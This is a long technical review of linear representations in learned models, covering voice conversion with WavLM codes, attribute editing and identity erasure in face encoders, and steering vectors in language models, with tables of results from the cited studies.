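In this example the offset also makes the words unintelligible, since each shifted code is equally far from both of Ben's sounds. LinearVC's offset leaves the words intact, so real voices must differ less than Anna's and Ben's do here. With a rotation of 30 degrees, Anna's codes start 0.52 away from Ben's, and the offset reduces this to 0.37. Each shifted code is 1.37 away from the wrong sound, so a listener would easily understand the words. The voice would be closer to Ben's but still clearly different, much like LinearVC's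 results with a constant vector.

*SSL-GMMVC* (Tanabu, Nishijima and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between WavLM codes before and after linear conversion and typically found 25 to 30 degrees. The angles were smallest for conversions between two women and largest between a man and a woman. The fitted matrix also shrank the codes along many directions as it rotated them. Some of this shrinkage may be unrelated to voices, because least squares makes smaller predictions where the training pairs are noisy.

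### One map or several

If the difference between Anna's and Ben's voices varies from one kind of sound to another, several maps should work better than one. Tanabu and colleagues test this with SSL-GMMVC, a converter that models frames as a mixture of K groups. Each group has its own matrix and offset, and a frame that belongs partly to several groups gets a weighted blend of their maps. With K = 1, the system is mathematically the same as LinearVC with an offset.

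They tested it on all 30 ordered pairs of six American speakers, using different numbers of training sentences. The table shows the EER, where higher is again better.

| Converter | 50 sentences | 100 | 200 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant vector | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| LinearVC, one map | 26.5% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 25.7% |
| SSL-GMMVC, two maps | 25.0% | 26.5% | 27.3% | 26.4% |
| SSL-GMMVC, four maps | – | 26.0% | 27.3% | 27.4% |

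Using more maps gains between half a point and two points, but only with enough data, because each map has over a million parameters to learn. Word error rates were slightly worse with more maps.

Listeners' ratings are too noisy to show whether the gain is audible. With 300 sentences, listeners rated similarity to the new speaker at 2.64 out of 4 for LinearVC, 2.90 for SSL-GMMVC with two maps, and 2.85 for SSL-GMMVC with four. But SSL-GMMVC with one map, which should sound the same as LinearVC, got 2.84.

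With two groups, the division roughly matched the phonetic distinction between sonorants (vowels and sounds such as m and l) and obstruents (such as p and s). The change of voice therefore seems to depend somewhat on the kind of sound. But a single matrix does nearly as well as these mixtures, and much better than a constant vector.

### What the nearest-neighbour pairing contributes

The pairing comes from kNN-VC, an earlier converter without a matrix, introduced in *Voice Conversion With Just Nearest Neighbors* (2023). According to *Private kNN-VC* (Franzreb, Das and colleagues, 2025), kNN-VC replaces each of Anna's frames with the average of the four most similar frames of Ben's. In the comparison by Kamper and colleagues, kNN-VC had a higher EER than LinearVC (38.9% against 33.6%) but also more word errors (5.7% against 4.9%).

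Speech made from Ben's own frames naturally sounds like Ben. It also keeps Anna's words, which is possible only if frames are similar mainly because they contain the same phone, and only secondarily because they come from the same person. Van Niekerk, Letendre and colleagues (2026), in *Factorized Self-Supervised Speech Tokenization*, list this as an assumption of their own system, which uses the same kind of pairing. LinearVC fits its matrix to reproduce the pairs, so much of its success depends on a property that WavLM already had.

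In the two-sound example, which lacks that property, Anna's second sound has the same code as Ben's first, (0, 1). The pairing would match both of Anna's sounds to Ben's first, and the fitted matrix would turn everything she said into that one sound, even though a perfect linear map exists. The pairing in this example is correct only for rotations of less than 45 degrees. LinearVC can recover a modest rotation between voices, but it would fail if the rotation were large.

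Pairing frames by nearest neighbour may also make voices look more alike than they are. It selects whichever of Ben's versions of a vowel is closest to Anna's, so the estimated change is probably too small. Parallel recordings, in which speakers read the same sentences, make it possible to avoid this by pairing frames by their position in the sentence. Tanabu and colleagues had such recordings but also used nearest neighbours.

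### What the vocoder contributes

Kamper and colleagues trained LinearVC's vocoder with the same strategy used for kNN-VC's. Franzreb and colleagues explain that this strategy imitates conversion by replacing the frames of each training recording with other frames from the same speaker. A vocoder trained this way can produce clean speech from codes that are slightly wrong. If a matrix brings Anna's frames close to Ben's, the vocoder may therefore correct some of the remaining error, and the EER would then overstate how accurately the matrix predicts Ben's codes.

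The vocoder probably doesn't explain why the constant vector does so badly. An offset might produce codes unlike those the vocoder was trained on, and the verifier would then reject the speech because of noise. But speech converted with a constant vector is as easy to understand as the rest, and it sounds almost as natural. In the tests by Tanabu and colleagues, a network that predicts ratings of naturalness from 1 to 5 gave it 4.08, compared with 4.33 for the full matrix. Such a small loss can hardly account for an EER below 1%.

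Vocoders work less well on codes that are further from those of real speech. Janse van Rensburg, van Niekerk and Kamper (2026), in *Interpreting Content and Speaker Characteristics in Factorised Self-Supervised Subspaces*, lowered the pitch of a recording by moving its codes in one direction. When they moved the codes of a low-pitched voice too far, the measured pitch suddenly rose again because the vocoder was adding noise. Poor output audio may therefore come from the vocoder rather than the geometry of the codes. Measuring how far the converted codes are from Ben's before they reach the vocoder would avoid this problem.

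### A content code that all speakers share

LinearVC needs a new matrix for every pair of people. Kamper and colleagues also tried to split each matrix into a part that removes Anna's voice and a part that adds Ben's. They start with one person's frames and find the nearest neighbour of each in every other person's speech. This gives a matrix X_k for each speaker k, in which row 10, for example, should contain the same sound whoever is speaking. They then look for a shared content matrix C and a matrix S_k for each speaker such that

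X_k ≈ C·S_k,

where C has only r columns. Each frame's content is then a list of r numbers, and S_k turns it into a WavLM code in speaker k's voice. Placing all the X_k side by side and applying singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the best approximation with a given number of dimensions, gives the answer directly. To convert Anna's speech, the system multiplies her codes by the pseudoinverse of S_Anna, which undoes S_Anna as far as possible, and then by S_Ben.

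The results depend on the rank r:

- With r = 16, a speech recognizer gets less than 4% of the characters wrong.
- With r = 24, the speech is easiest to understand.
- As r increases further, the voice gets closer to the new speaker's.
- Above r = 200, the voice gets less similar again, probably because the content code now has room for part of the original voice.

Kamper and colleagues chose r = 100, which gave an EER of 35.2% and a word error rate of 4.7%, about the same as LinearVC with a full matrix. The decline above r = 200 resembles what happens in AutoVC when its bottleneck is too wide, although this method involves no network training.

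Van Niekerk and colleagues reduced r to 12 in Facto, a system that turns speech into discrete units. A small speech recognizer made fewer character errors with these 12 numbers per frame (9.0%) than with all 1,024 from WavLM (10.9%). The 12 numbers can't contain more information about the words than the full 1,024, but they apparently make that information easier to use.

They also prove that, if speech really has the form C·S_k plus random noise, the error in the estimated content space shrinks like 1/√K as the number of speakers K grows, except for a part due to the noise. Content spaces computed from separate groups of speakers did become more alike at this rate. But the factorization determines only the space, not the axes within it, because for any invertible matrix H, replacing C with C·H and S_k with H⁻¹·S_k leaves every product unchanged. The identifiability theorems leave the same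 kind of ambiguity, except that H is linear and so keeps straight lines straight.

### Does this amount to disentanglement?

Kamper and colleagues infer from LinearVC's success that speech models "implicitly disentangle" phones from speaker identity, and conclude that the two lie in distinct subspaces. The two-sound example shows that this doesn't follow. In that example, a matrix converts Anna's voice into Ben's perfectly, and the factorization is exact, with Anna's codes as C. But the code (0, 1) is both Anna's second sound and Ben's first, so it doesn't identify the sound unless the speaker is known. The sound and the speaker can't lie in separate subspaces either. If every code were a sum m + u + v, with u depending on the sound and v on the speaker, the step from the first sound to the second would be the same for both people, but it is (−1, 1) for Anna and (−1, −1) for Ben.

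Success with an unrestricted matrix is even less informative. English has about 39 phones by the count used here, and WavLM's codes have 1,024 dimensions. As long as none of Anna's 39 average codes is a linear combination of the others, some matrix will map them all exactly onto Ben's. A rotation can match the two sets only if they have the same shape, so the 27.7% for rotations is more informative than the 31.8% for unrestricted matrices. It suggests that Anna's and Ben's sounds form roughly the same pattern but rotated. It does not suggest that voice has its own subspace.

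The constant vector is a more direct test of whether speaker and content occupy separate subspaces. If they did, one vector could turn any of Anna's codes into Ben's, by the same reasoning as for faces, and a matrix could do no better. An EER of 7.7% is hard to reconcile with separate subspaces, at least for WavLM's sixth layer.

*Eta-WavLM* (Ruggiero, Testa and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea in WavLM's fifteenth layer. It fitted a linear formula to predict a recording's codes from a speaker embedding, then subtracted the prediction from every frame. The subtraction reduced a ten-speaker classifier's accuracy from 82.3% to 55.7% (chance is 10%), so a good deal of identity information remained. The choice of embedding may be part of the reason, since accuracy after subtraction was about 66% with either of two other speaker encoders. The subtraction still made the paper's voice converter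 better at both words and voices.

How can an additive model fail if speaker and phone directions are nearly orthogonal? The models and layers differ, but there is also a mathematical reason. Any code can be written as

m + u(phone) + v(speaker) + w(phone, speaker),

where w is whatever is peculiar to one speaker's version of one phone. If everyone says every phone equally often, w can be defined so that it cancels out when the codes are averaged by speaker or by phone. Liu and colleagues and Mohamed and colleagues computed their directions from such averages, so their measurements can't detect w. A constant vector can't change w either, but a rotation can.

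*Universal Speech Content Factorization* (Li Xinyuan, Cai and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence for separation than LinearVC. It fitted one matrix that extracts the content code from anyone's speech. This would be impossible in the two-sound example, because the matrix would have to turn (0, 1) into two different contents, but it nearly works with real speech. For speakers not used in the fitting, the word error rate after conversion was 3.0%, compared with 2.2% using a matrix made for each original speaker. Similarity to the target speaker was the same. Van Niekerk and colleagues also fitted a universal matrix, and it recovered the content code more accurately than inverting the speaker's own matrix did. A linear formula can therefore extract the words from a WavLM code without a separate input identifying the speaker.

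### What the content code still holds

The content code still carries some information about identity. Li Xinyuan and colleagues had a verifier compare frames of the same phone, so that differences in what people said couldn't help it. A low EER means that the codes reveal the speaker. The EER was 21.8% for WavLM's codes and 36.4% for the content code, still well below the 50% expected from guessing. Increasing the rank from 75 to 1,024 only lowered the content code's EER to 35.3%, so the improvement over WavLM doesn't come from squeezing the code into fewer dimensions.

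Some of what remains is average pitch, one of the most obvious differences between voices. Van Niekerk and colleagues trained a network to predict the average pitch of a recording from Facto's 12 content numbers. Its predictions explained 77% of the variance, compared with 86% from the full WavLM codes. However, Facto is supposed to keep the melody of a sentence, and a code that does so can easily reveal whether the whole melody is high or low.

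Janse van Rensburg and colleagues found that both the speaker and content parts of the factorization encode pitch. The direction in which the speaker matrices differ most is strongly associated with both pitch and gender. Moving along it varied the average pitch between about 100 and 250 Hz, and the voice also began to sound like that of the other sex. One of the content dimensions controlled pitch over a similar range without this side effect, by changing what they describe as the speaking style.

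The matrices also leave timing unchanged, because they act on one frame at a time. Franzreb and colleagues showed how much timing can reveal about the original speaker in kNN-VC, which also works frame by frame. A verifier trained on converted speech recognized the original speakers with an EER of 10.4%. Replacing each phone's length with one predicted from the phone sequence raised the EER to 22.5%, without any other change to the voice.

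## Editing and erasing identity in image models with linear directions

In speech models, adding a constant vector only partly changes the speaker, and projecting out the speaker subspace leaves some identity behind. Researchers have tried both operations on faces, adding vectors to the codes of face generators to change a face and projecting directions out of the codes of image encoders to hide whose face it is.

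### Finding a direction in a face generator

Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, looked for directions in PGGAN and StyleGAN, two networks that generate faces from random codes of 512 numbers. To find the direction for age, they took four steps:

1. Generate 500,000 faces and score how old each one looks with a separate classifier.
2. Keep the codes of the 10,000 oldest-looking and the 10,000 youngest-looking faces.
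3. Fit a linear classifier to 70% of these codes. It separates old from young with a flat boundary.
4. Take the vector n of length 1 that is perpendicular to the boundary.

Adding αn to a face's code z then makes the face look older, or younger if α is negative. Shen and colleagues found directions for pose, smiling, gender and eyeglasses in the same way.

PGGAN's boundaries correctly classified over 95% of the remaining extreme faces, but accuracy fell to over 75% on the 480,000 faces in between. Some of those errors may come from the classifier that supplied the labels. The directions still produce gradual changes. For example, moving the code along the pose direction turns a face little by little, although the fitting used only the labels "left" and "right". If the code moves too far, however, the generator produces a different person.

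### Attributes that move together

If an attribute's score is a linear function of the code, the side effects of editing it are easy to predict. Let n₁ be the age direction and n₂ the gender direction, and let the gender score be λ₂(n₂·z). Adding αn₁ to the code changes the gender score by αλ₂(n₁·n₂), which is zero only if the two directions are perpendicular. They aren't perpendicular in PGGAN, where an edit that raised the age score by 0.50 also raised the score for looking male by 0.35. Age, gender and eyeglasses are strongly correlated in PGGAN's training photographs too, so the generator apparently learned the correlation from them.

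To reduce the side effect, Shen and colleagues replace n₁ with

n₁ − (n₁·n₂)n₂,

which is perpendicular to n₂. Moving along the new direction leaves the gender score alone but, as in style transfer, projection also removes part of what it was meant to keep. If n₁ is (0.8, 0.6) and n₂ is (1, 0), the same amount of ageing now takes a step 1.67 times as long, and long steps are the ones that change the person. In the examples Shen and colleagues show, the method did make faces older without making them look more male.

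StyleGAN has a second set of codes, called W, which a small network computes from the random ones. The attribute directions in W are already almost perpendicular, so projection barely changes them. Editing age in W raised the male score by only 0.03, but it raised the eyeglasses score by 0.20, even though the formula predicts almost no effect. Perpendicular directions therefore don't guarantee independent edits. Shen and colleagues suggest that flat boundaries may fit these codes poorly.

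The edits also affect identity. A face-recognition network compared each face in W before and after editing, on a scale where 0 means no change. The average change was 0.21 for smiling, 0.28 for age, 0.37 for eyeglasses, 0.40 for gender and 0.46 for pose. Turning the head doesn't change a person's identity, so the network is probably responding to pose as well as to identity.

### Swapping layers instead of adding a vector

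None of these is an identity direction. Le and Carlsson (2022) point out in *StyleID* that identity, unlike smiling, has no obvious scale on which to place everyone. To anonymize photographs, they looked for the part of a StyleGAN2 code that determines who the person is.

Their codes have 18 layers of 512 numbers, each of which feeds a different stage of the generator. The early layers mostly affect pose and the shape of the face, and the late ones affect colour and fine texture. Le and Carlsson swapped groups of layers between the codes of two people and scored each swap by

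(change in identity) − 1.25 × (change in attributes),

with both changes rescaled to the same range. Recognition networks measured the identity change, and a classifier for 40 attributes measured the other. The best three neighbouring layers were 5, 6 and 7, while the best three individually were 5, 7 and 9.

Swapping three layers is a linear operation. It takes 1,536 numbers from one code and the remaining 7,680 from another, so it tests whether those 1,536 numbers form a subspace that holds only identity. The swap moved the face towards the new person, but it often changed age and gender too. Across swaps of layers 5 to 7, the attributes whose changes correlated most with the change in identity were "Wearing Lipstick", "Male" and "Heavy Makeup".

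Le and Carlsson treat this as a shortcoming and suggest correcting the new face's gender before the swap. It is a shortcoming if the aim is to hide who someone is while keeping their apparent age and gender, but it could be correct for a film studio that wants a particular actor's face.

They also swapped individual numbers, starting with the highest-scoring. When they swapped fewer than 1,000, people saw little difference in the face, but the change was enough to fool recognition networks. Because recognition networks had helped choose the numbers, this is better evidence about what those networks respond to than about what makes a face recognizable to people.

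### Projecting identity out of a code

Erasure starts from a code and removes whatever part of it lies in an identity subspace. Let the columns of U be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span this subspace. The matrix

P = I − UUᵀ

projects any code onto the complement, meaning the directions perpendicular to all of them. Style-transfer systems remove a content direction in the same way.

The subspace can come from each person's average code, just as the speaker directions in speech models came from each speaker's average. Averaging the codes of a person's photographs should cancel most of the differences in pose, lighting and background. After subtracting the average over all people, singular value decomposition gives the directions in which the personal averages vary most, and the first r of these become the columns of U.

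*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why averages matter by proving that linear classifiers can learn nothing useful about a set of groups if and only if all the groups have the same average code. The proof that equal averages are sufficient is short. A linear classifier's average output for a group is its output for the group's average code, so groups with the same average code also have the same average output. With the usual convex losses, variation around that average output can only increase the expected loss, so the classifier does best by ignoring the code and always giving the same answer.

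Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an older method, uses trained classifiers instead of averages. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) train a linear classifier to predict the unwanted attribute, project out the directions it uses, train another on what is left, and repeat. They ran 35 rounds to remove gender from word embeddings and concluded that gender occupies dozens to hundreds of directions. But in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) got comparable protection against linear classifiers by removing a single direction, the difference between the two groups' averages. The number of directions a method removes is therefore a poor guide to how many the attribute occupies.

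LEACE also equalizes the averages, but it changes the codes as little as possible. It rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, projects out the differences between the averages, and undoes the rescaling. Suppose a code has two numbers, x and y, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Their correlation is 0.5, and two people's averages differ only in x. Orthogonal projection removes this difference by turning (x, y) into (0, y), an average squared change of 1. LEACE removes it by replacing x with the best linear guess from y, which gives (0.5y, y) and an average squared change of 0.75.

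If the codes already have mean 0, equal variances and no correlations, the rescaling does nothing and LEACE becomes an ordinary projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that, under these conditions, erasing a concept by removing its steering vector is a special case of LEACE.

### The Persona Identities study

In *From Measurement to Mitigation* (April 2026), George, Yeh and colleagues at Persona Identities, an identity-verification company, applied the projection from personal averages to faces. Such companies want to spot doctored or reused photographs, but privacy rules often prevent them from using face recognition. They therefore use general image encoders, and need to know how much these encoders reveal about who is in a picture.

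The study covers CLIP, DINOv2, DINOv3 and SSCD, which detects copied images. George and colleagues removed 256 directions from DINOv2's codes and 192 from those of each other model. They estimated the directions from 20 photographs of each of 320 people, and trained a linear verifier on the same people. The verifier multiplies two codes by a learned matrix and classifies them as the same person if the angle between the resulting vectors is small enough. The researchers set the verifier's threshold on 80 other people and tested it on a further 80.

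The table shows the true-accept rate, the share of same-person pairs that the verifier accepts, at a threshold meant to accept only one in 10,000 different-person pairs. The verifier had 16 photographs of each person in the training set.

| Encoder | CelebA, before | CelebA, after | VGGFace2, before | VGGFace2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 5.7% | 4.4% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 6.8% | 2.8% | 5.6% | 0.5% |
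| SSCD | 9.8% | 4.4% | 4.5% | 0.5% |
| CLIP | 19.8% | 13.0% | 14.1% | 2.3% |
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 94.0% | – | 79.6% | – |

The general encoders reveal far less about identity than ArcFace even before projection. After projection, however, CLIP's true-accept rate is still 2.3% on VGGFace2 and 13.0% on CelebA. At chance, a verifier would accept same-person pairs as rarely as strangers, or 0.01% of the time, so these rates are 230 and 1,300 times chance. They don't support George and colleagues' summary that projection drives linear access to "near-chance". The CelebA rate also exceeds the 5% maximum that they give as an example target for choosing how many directions to remove.

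The exact rates are unreliable. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. In a separate experiment with the same numbers of training people, photographs and removed directions, CLIP's rate on CelebA fell from 7.3% to 3.5% instead of from 19.8% to 13.0%. The projection clearly reduced CLIP's leakage in both experiments, but the size of the reduction is uncertain.

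A projection estimated on one collection of photographs also worked on the other, which suggests that the directions are not specific to one collection. Using the VGGFace2 directions on CelebA lowered CLIP's rate to 10.2%, slightly lower than with CelebA's own directions.

George and colleagues also argue that the two subspaces are nearly the same because, for every encoder, the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, has a cosine above 0.99. This is much weaker evidence, because the subspaces are so large that two random ones would also contain nearly identical directions. For DINOv3, each subspace fills half of a 384-dimensional space, and the highest cosine between two random subspaces of that size is about 1.00. For CLIP, it would be about 0.97.

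### Why 200 directions are not an identity direction

Identity can hardly be a single direction. If people were spread evenly along one, a verifier that mistook two strangers for the same person only once in 10,000 comparisons would have to reject any two photographs that differed by more than 1/20,000 of the whole range. Two photographs of Anna would almost never be that close. The difference between Anna's and Ben's average codes still gives a direction from one to the other, but the direction from Anna to Clara is different.

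The number 192 does not measure how many directions identity occupies. An average of 20 photographs still contains some chance variation in lighting and pose, so the averages of 320 people would normally span 319 directions even if identity needed only ten. The effect of removing more directions is more informative. In the experiment where CLIP started at 7.3% on CelebA, removing the 64 main directions lowered its rate only to 6.6%, removing 128 lowered it to 5.7%, and removing 192 lowered it to 3.5%. If a handful of directions held most of what the verifier used, removing the first 64 should have lowered the rate much more. Identity looks more concentrated in DINOv3, whose rate fell from 6.2% to 2.3% when the first 64 were removed.

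Any drop in the verifier's performance may be partly unrelated to identity, because removing 192 directions discards three eighths of CLIP's 512 dimensions and half of DINOv3's. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from language models, they also tried erasing random subspaces of the same size and found little or no effect. George and colleagues report no such comparison, so it isn't clear how much worse the verifier would do if they removed 192 random directions.

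### What else goes when identity goes

George and colleagues tested whether the projected codes could still be used to classify objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They labeled each picture according to the pictures most similar to it. Accuracy was 98.3% of its original value for CLIP, 100.1% for DINOv2 and 97.3% for DINOv3. It was only 85.4% for SSCD, which is not meant for classification, but SSCD kept 95.0% of its performance at finding copies. LEACE did about equally well.

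These results are encouraging for a company searching for similar backgrounds. They provide little evidence about whether the encoders separate identity from the rest of a face, because telling a dog from a lorry doesn't require any information that varies between faces. To test that separation, an experimenter would have to check whether information about expression, pose and lighting remains after the projection.

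Completely erasing identity also erases facial attributes that stay fixed across a person's photographs, such as gender and eye colour. If everyone has the same average code, the average code of all the men equals that of all the women, so no linear classifier can learn gender from the codes. StyleID had a similar problem, in that gender followed identity. George and colleagues don't erase identity completely, since they remove fewer directions than the averages span.

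In their appendix, they tried to alter a face's code so that a linear classifier changed its prediction of the person's gender while the code stayed close enough to the original to count as the same person. For CLIP, this worked for 9.2% of women before the projection and 13.4% after it. For men, the rate rose from 6.6% to 11.8%. For DINOv2, it roughly doubled, from about 14% to between 26% and 29%. The success rate rose in seven of the eight comparisons. One possible reason is that the projection removes part of the gender information and leaves the codes closer to the classifier's boundary. For ArcFace, the alteration worked for 81.2% of women and 73.6% of men.

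Erasing an attribute also causes problems when it is merely correlated with another. Suppose 70% of people with glasses are old, compared with 30% of people without, and an encoder gives old people an age score of 1 and young people 0. The average scores are then 0.7 with glasses and 0.3 without. Erasing glasses means making these averages equal, for example by subtracting 0.4 from the score of everyone who wears them. But old people now score 0.6 with glasses and 1 without, so the age score can be used to tell which old people wear glasses.

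He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that some version of this is unavoidable. If two attributes are correlated, a code can't hide one of them from linear classifiers both overall and within each group defined by the other, unless it also gives up all linear information about the other. (Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that gender could remain readable among nurses, say, after its removal from the data as a whole.)

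He and colleagues measured how much erasure harms diagnosis from chest X-rays. They erased information about whether a patient had a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. After LEACE, a linear classifier's AUROC for detecting a collapsed lung fell from 0.907 to 0.731, and an attacker who knew the diagnosis could still detect the tube with an AUROC of 0.771. When the researchers instead equalized the averages separately for patients with and without a collapsed lung, the AUROC for diagnosis rose back to 0.865 and the attacker did no better.

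### Why linear erasure does not certify absence

Giving two people's codes the same average prevents a fitted linear probe from telling them apart, but the codes can still contain identity information. Suppose Anna's codes are −1 and 1, equally often, and Ben's are always 0. Both averages are 0, so LEACE would change nothing, and a fitted logistic probe would give every code the same probability of being Anna's. Yet squaring the codes would separate the two people without error. Even a cut-off at 0.5 would be right 75% of the time if both people were equally common, because the theorem concerns the loss that a probe minimizes, not the accuracy of every cut-off.

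Real codes behave similarly. After INLP removed gender from word embeddings, a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a network with one hidden layer still got 85.0%. He et al. found a similar gap for facial attributes in CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP and MAE. On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe's AUROC was exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On photographs of other people, the linear probe scored 0.538 to 0.554 and a small nonlinear network scored 0.863 to 0.903. The attributes were traits such as smiling, so these results don't measure how much identity would survive.

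George and colleagues tested a nonlinear identity verifier, a network with two hidden layers. After the projection, it accepted only 0.5% of same-person pairs with CLIP on CelebA, down from 26.9%, and none on VGGFace2. The linear verifier still accepted 13.0% on CelebA. A network of this kind should be able to do roughly what a linear verifier does, and more, so its much lower rate suggests that it was poorly trained rather than that the information was gone. George and colleagues warn that the result does not guarantee protection against nonlinear attacks.

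They also used four methods to reconstruct faces from codes. Depending on the method, 67% to 100% of reconstructions from face-recognition codes passed as the right person, compared with at most 9% for any general encoder. The projection made little consistent difference. With one method, CLIP's rate fell from 7.0% to 2.0%, and with another it rose from 6.0% to 6.5%. Because so few reconstructions from the general encoders' original codes passed, these tests can't show whether the projection removed anything.

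## Steering vectors and the linear representation hypothesis in language models

Adding an age vector to a StyleGAN code makes a face look older, although it may also add glasses. Researchers steer language models in the same way, by adding a vector to a model's internal activations to make its answers, for example, more honest or closer to a particular author's style.

### How to make a steering vector

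A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a code for every token at every layer. Llama 2-7B-Chat, the model that Braun (2025) studied in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers and codes of 4,096 numbers. To make a steering vector, an experimenter collects codes from one layer for texts that show some behaviour and texts that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

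v = (average code with the behaviour) − (average code without it)

To steer the model, the experimenter adds a multiple of v to each code h at that layer while the model writes:

h′ = h + λv

The number λ sets the strength, and a negative λ pushes the model away from the behaviour.

One of Braun's 36 datasets tests for short-sightedness. A question offers 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, as options A and B. Braun ran each question through the model twice, once with each answer filled in, and averaged the difference between the two codes over 250 questions. Both runs contain the same question, so its subject cancels out. According to the last of the four claims, editing with this one vector should change the model's patience and nothing else.

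### One name for several hypotheses

The usual justification for steering is the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that used the term by December 2025, 447 of them from that year alone. They distinguish two common versions:

- **Strong:** networks represent all the features they use as directions.
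- **Weak:** networks represent some of the features they use as directions.

Researchers have found several counterexamples to the strong version, and one is enough to refute it. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, so moving one day forward is a seventh of a turn. The step from Monday to Tuesday therefore points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. No single vector can move every day to the next, just as no single offset could turn both of Anna's sounds into Ben's.

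The weak version of the hypothesis is almost impossible to refute, because failing to find a direction for one feature doesn't rule out directions for others. It is also not very useful, because finding a direction for one feature in one model doesn't show that the same method will work for other features or models.

Whether a feature looks linear can depend on how the researcher defines it. Linear probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello distinguished black discs from white ones with only 62% to 75% accuracy. When the probes classified discs as "mine" or "yours" instead, accuracy was 99%. Lee and colleagues therefore want researchers to specify the model, layer, feature and data whenever they claim linearity.

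Park and colleagues gave a more precise version in 2024. It covers concepts defined by pairs of words that differ in one respect, such as "king" and "queen". As Lee and colleagues explain, it combines three statements about such a concept:

- The differences within all the pairs lie in a shared subspace.
- A linear probe can measure the concept.
- Adding a vector can change the concept.

Two concepts are causally separable if each can change without the other. Gender and language are separable, for example, because a word can change from male to female in either English or French. Park and colleagues look for an inner product (a rule for measuring lengths and angles) that makes causally separable concepts perpendicular. They call it the causal inner product, and it also links the probe that measures a concept to the vector that changes it.

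Changing coordinates can easily make two directions perpendicular. In the earlier style-transfer example, the content direction was (1, 0) and the style direction was (0.6, 0.8), which are not perpendicular by the ordinary rule. But if we describe each code by its units of content and style, the same two directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are. Park and colleagues' claim is substantial only because one rule has to work for all causally separable concepts at once.

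In LLaMA 2 7B, concepts such as gender and translation were perpendicular under this rule, but Lee and colleagues cite later work showing that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with so many dimensions. The theory also covers only a model's last layer, while steering often works best in the middle layers.

Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that the hypothesis is a family of claims about different mathematical objects. A feature could be a displacement between codes, a formula for reading codes, one term in a sum of many directions, or a subspace. Representations of the weekdays form a circle, which contradicts the claim that every feature is a single direction but is compatible with a claim about subspaces, because the circle lies in a plane.

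Steering vectors and probe weights are easy to confuse because both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose a network's codes have two numbers, and a steering vector and a probe's weights are both (1, 1). If we double the first number in every code and halve the weights that the next layer applies to it, the network still computes the same function. But the steering vector becomes (2, 1), while the probe's weights must become (0.5, 1) to give the same readings. The cosine similarity between the two falls from 1 to 0.8.

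Rescalings of this kind are always possible in some parts of a language model, so Yao and colleagues conclude that angles measured there are not properties of the model's function. They also criticise a well-known study of why models refuse requests for reporting the results of two different operations as evidence for a single refusal direction. The study added a vector to the codes, where the vector's length matters, and separately projected its direction out of them, where length doesn't matter.

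### Three concepts in two dimensions

A space with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions, and a language model probably uses many more concepts than that. Superposition is the idea that the model stores the extra concepts as overlapping directions.

The smallest example has three concepts in a plane. Give each a vector of length 1, with 120 degrees between them:

a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

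The dot product of a code with a concept's vector gives the reading of that concept. Adding a₁ to a code raises the reading of the first concept by 1 and lowers the readings of the other two by 0.5 each, since cos 120° = −0.5. No inner product can prevent this kind of interference, because three directions in a plane can't all be perpendicular to one another.

The overlap does little harm if the concepts rarely occur together. When only the first is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and a network that ignores negative readings gets the right answer. When the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identify the right concepts. But when all three are present, their vectors add up to zero, which is the same code as when none are present.

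Interference between any two concepts should be much weaker in a real model. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/64, or ±0.016. But if 100 other concepts are present at full strength, their combined effect on a reading is typically about ±10/64, or ±0.16.

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a similar example in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* to argue that steering always has side effects. They keep the assumption that concepts are directions but allow the directions to overlap. For a given text, the axis of their cylinder is the vector from the text's current code to the code of a version that expresses the desired concept. A steering vector averaged over many texts will deviate from the axis of any particular text. They claim that the direction of this error matters, because the error helps the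 concept to appear in some "sensitive sectors" around the axis and hinders it in others.

They also argue that nobody can predict the sectors from the axis. In the three-concept example, a₁ + a₂ + a₃ = 0, so adding a₁ is the same as subtracting both a₂ and a₃. Someone who sees only the difference between two codes therefore can't tell whether the first concept became stronger or the other two became weaker.

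Gao and colleagues tested their hypothesis on 100 concepts with Gemma-2B-IT and LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Removing the off-axis part of the steering vector kept the text coherent for longer, but the concept then appeared only at greater strengths. They also tested whether pairs of texts with similar axes needed similar steering strengths, and found almost no correlation (−0.034). The hypothesis predicts this, but so does any theory in which steering depends on something other than the axis. The lack of correlation could also result from noise, since a language model judged when each concept first appeared.

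### Which behaviours can be steered

Some behaviours respond much better to steering than others, and for some questions the vector pushes the model the wrong way. Braun found that steering worked better when, in the training data, the differences for individual questions pointed in similar directions and the codes with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector. Braun concludes that steering fails when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents a behaviour.

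Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 datasets covering personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

SNR = ‖v‖² / (total variance with the behaviour + total variance without it)

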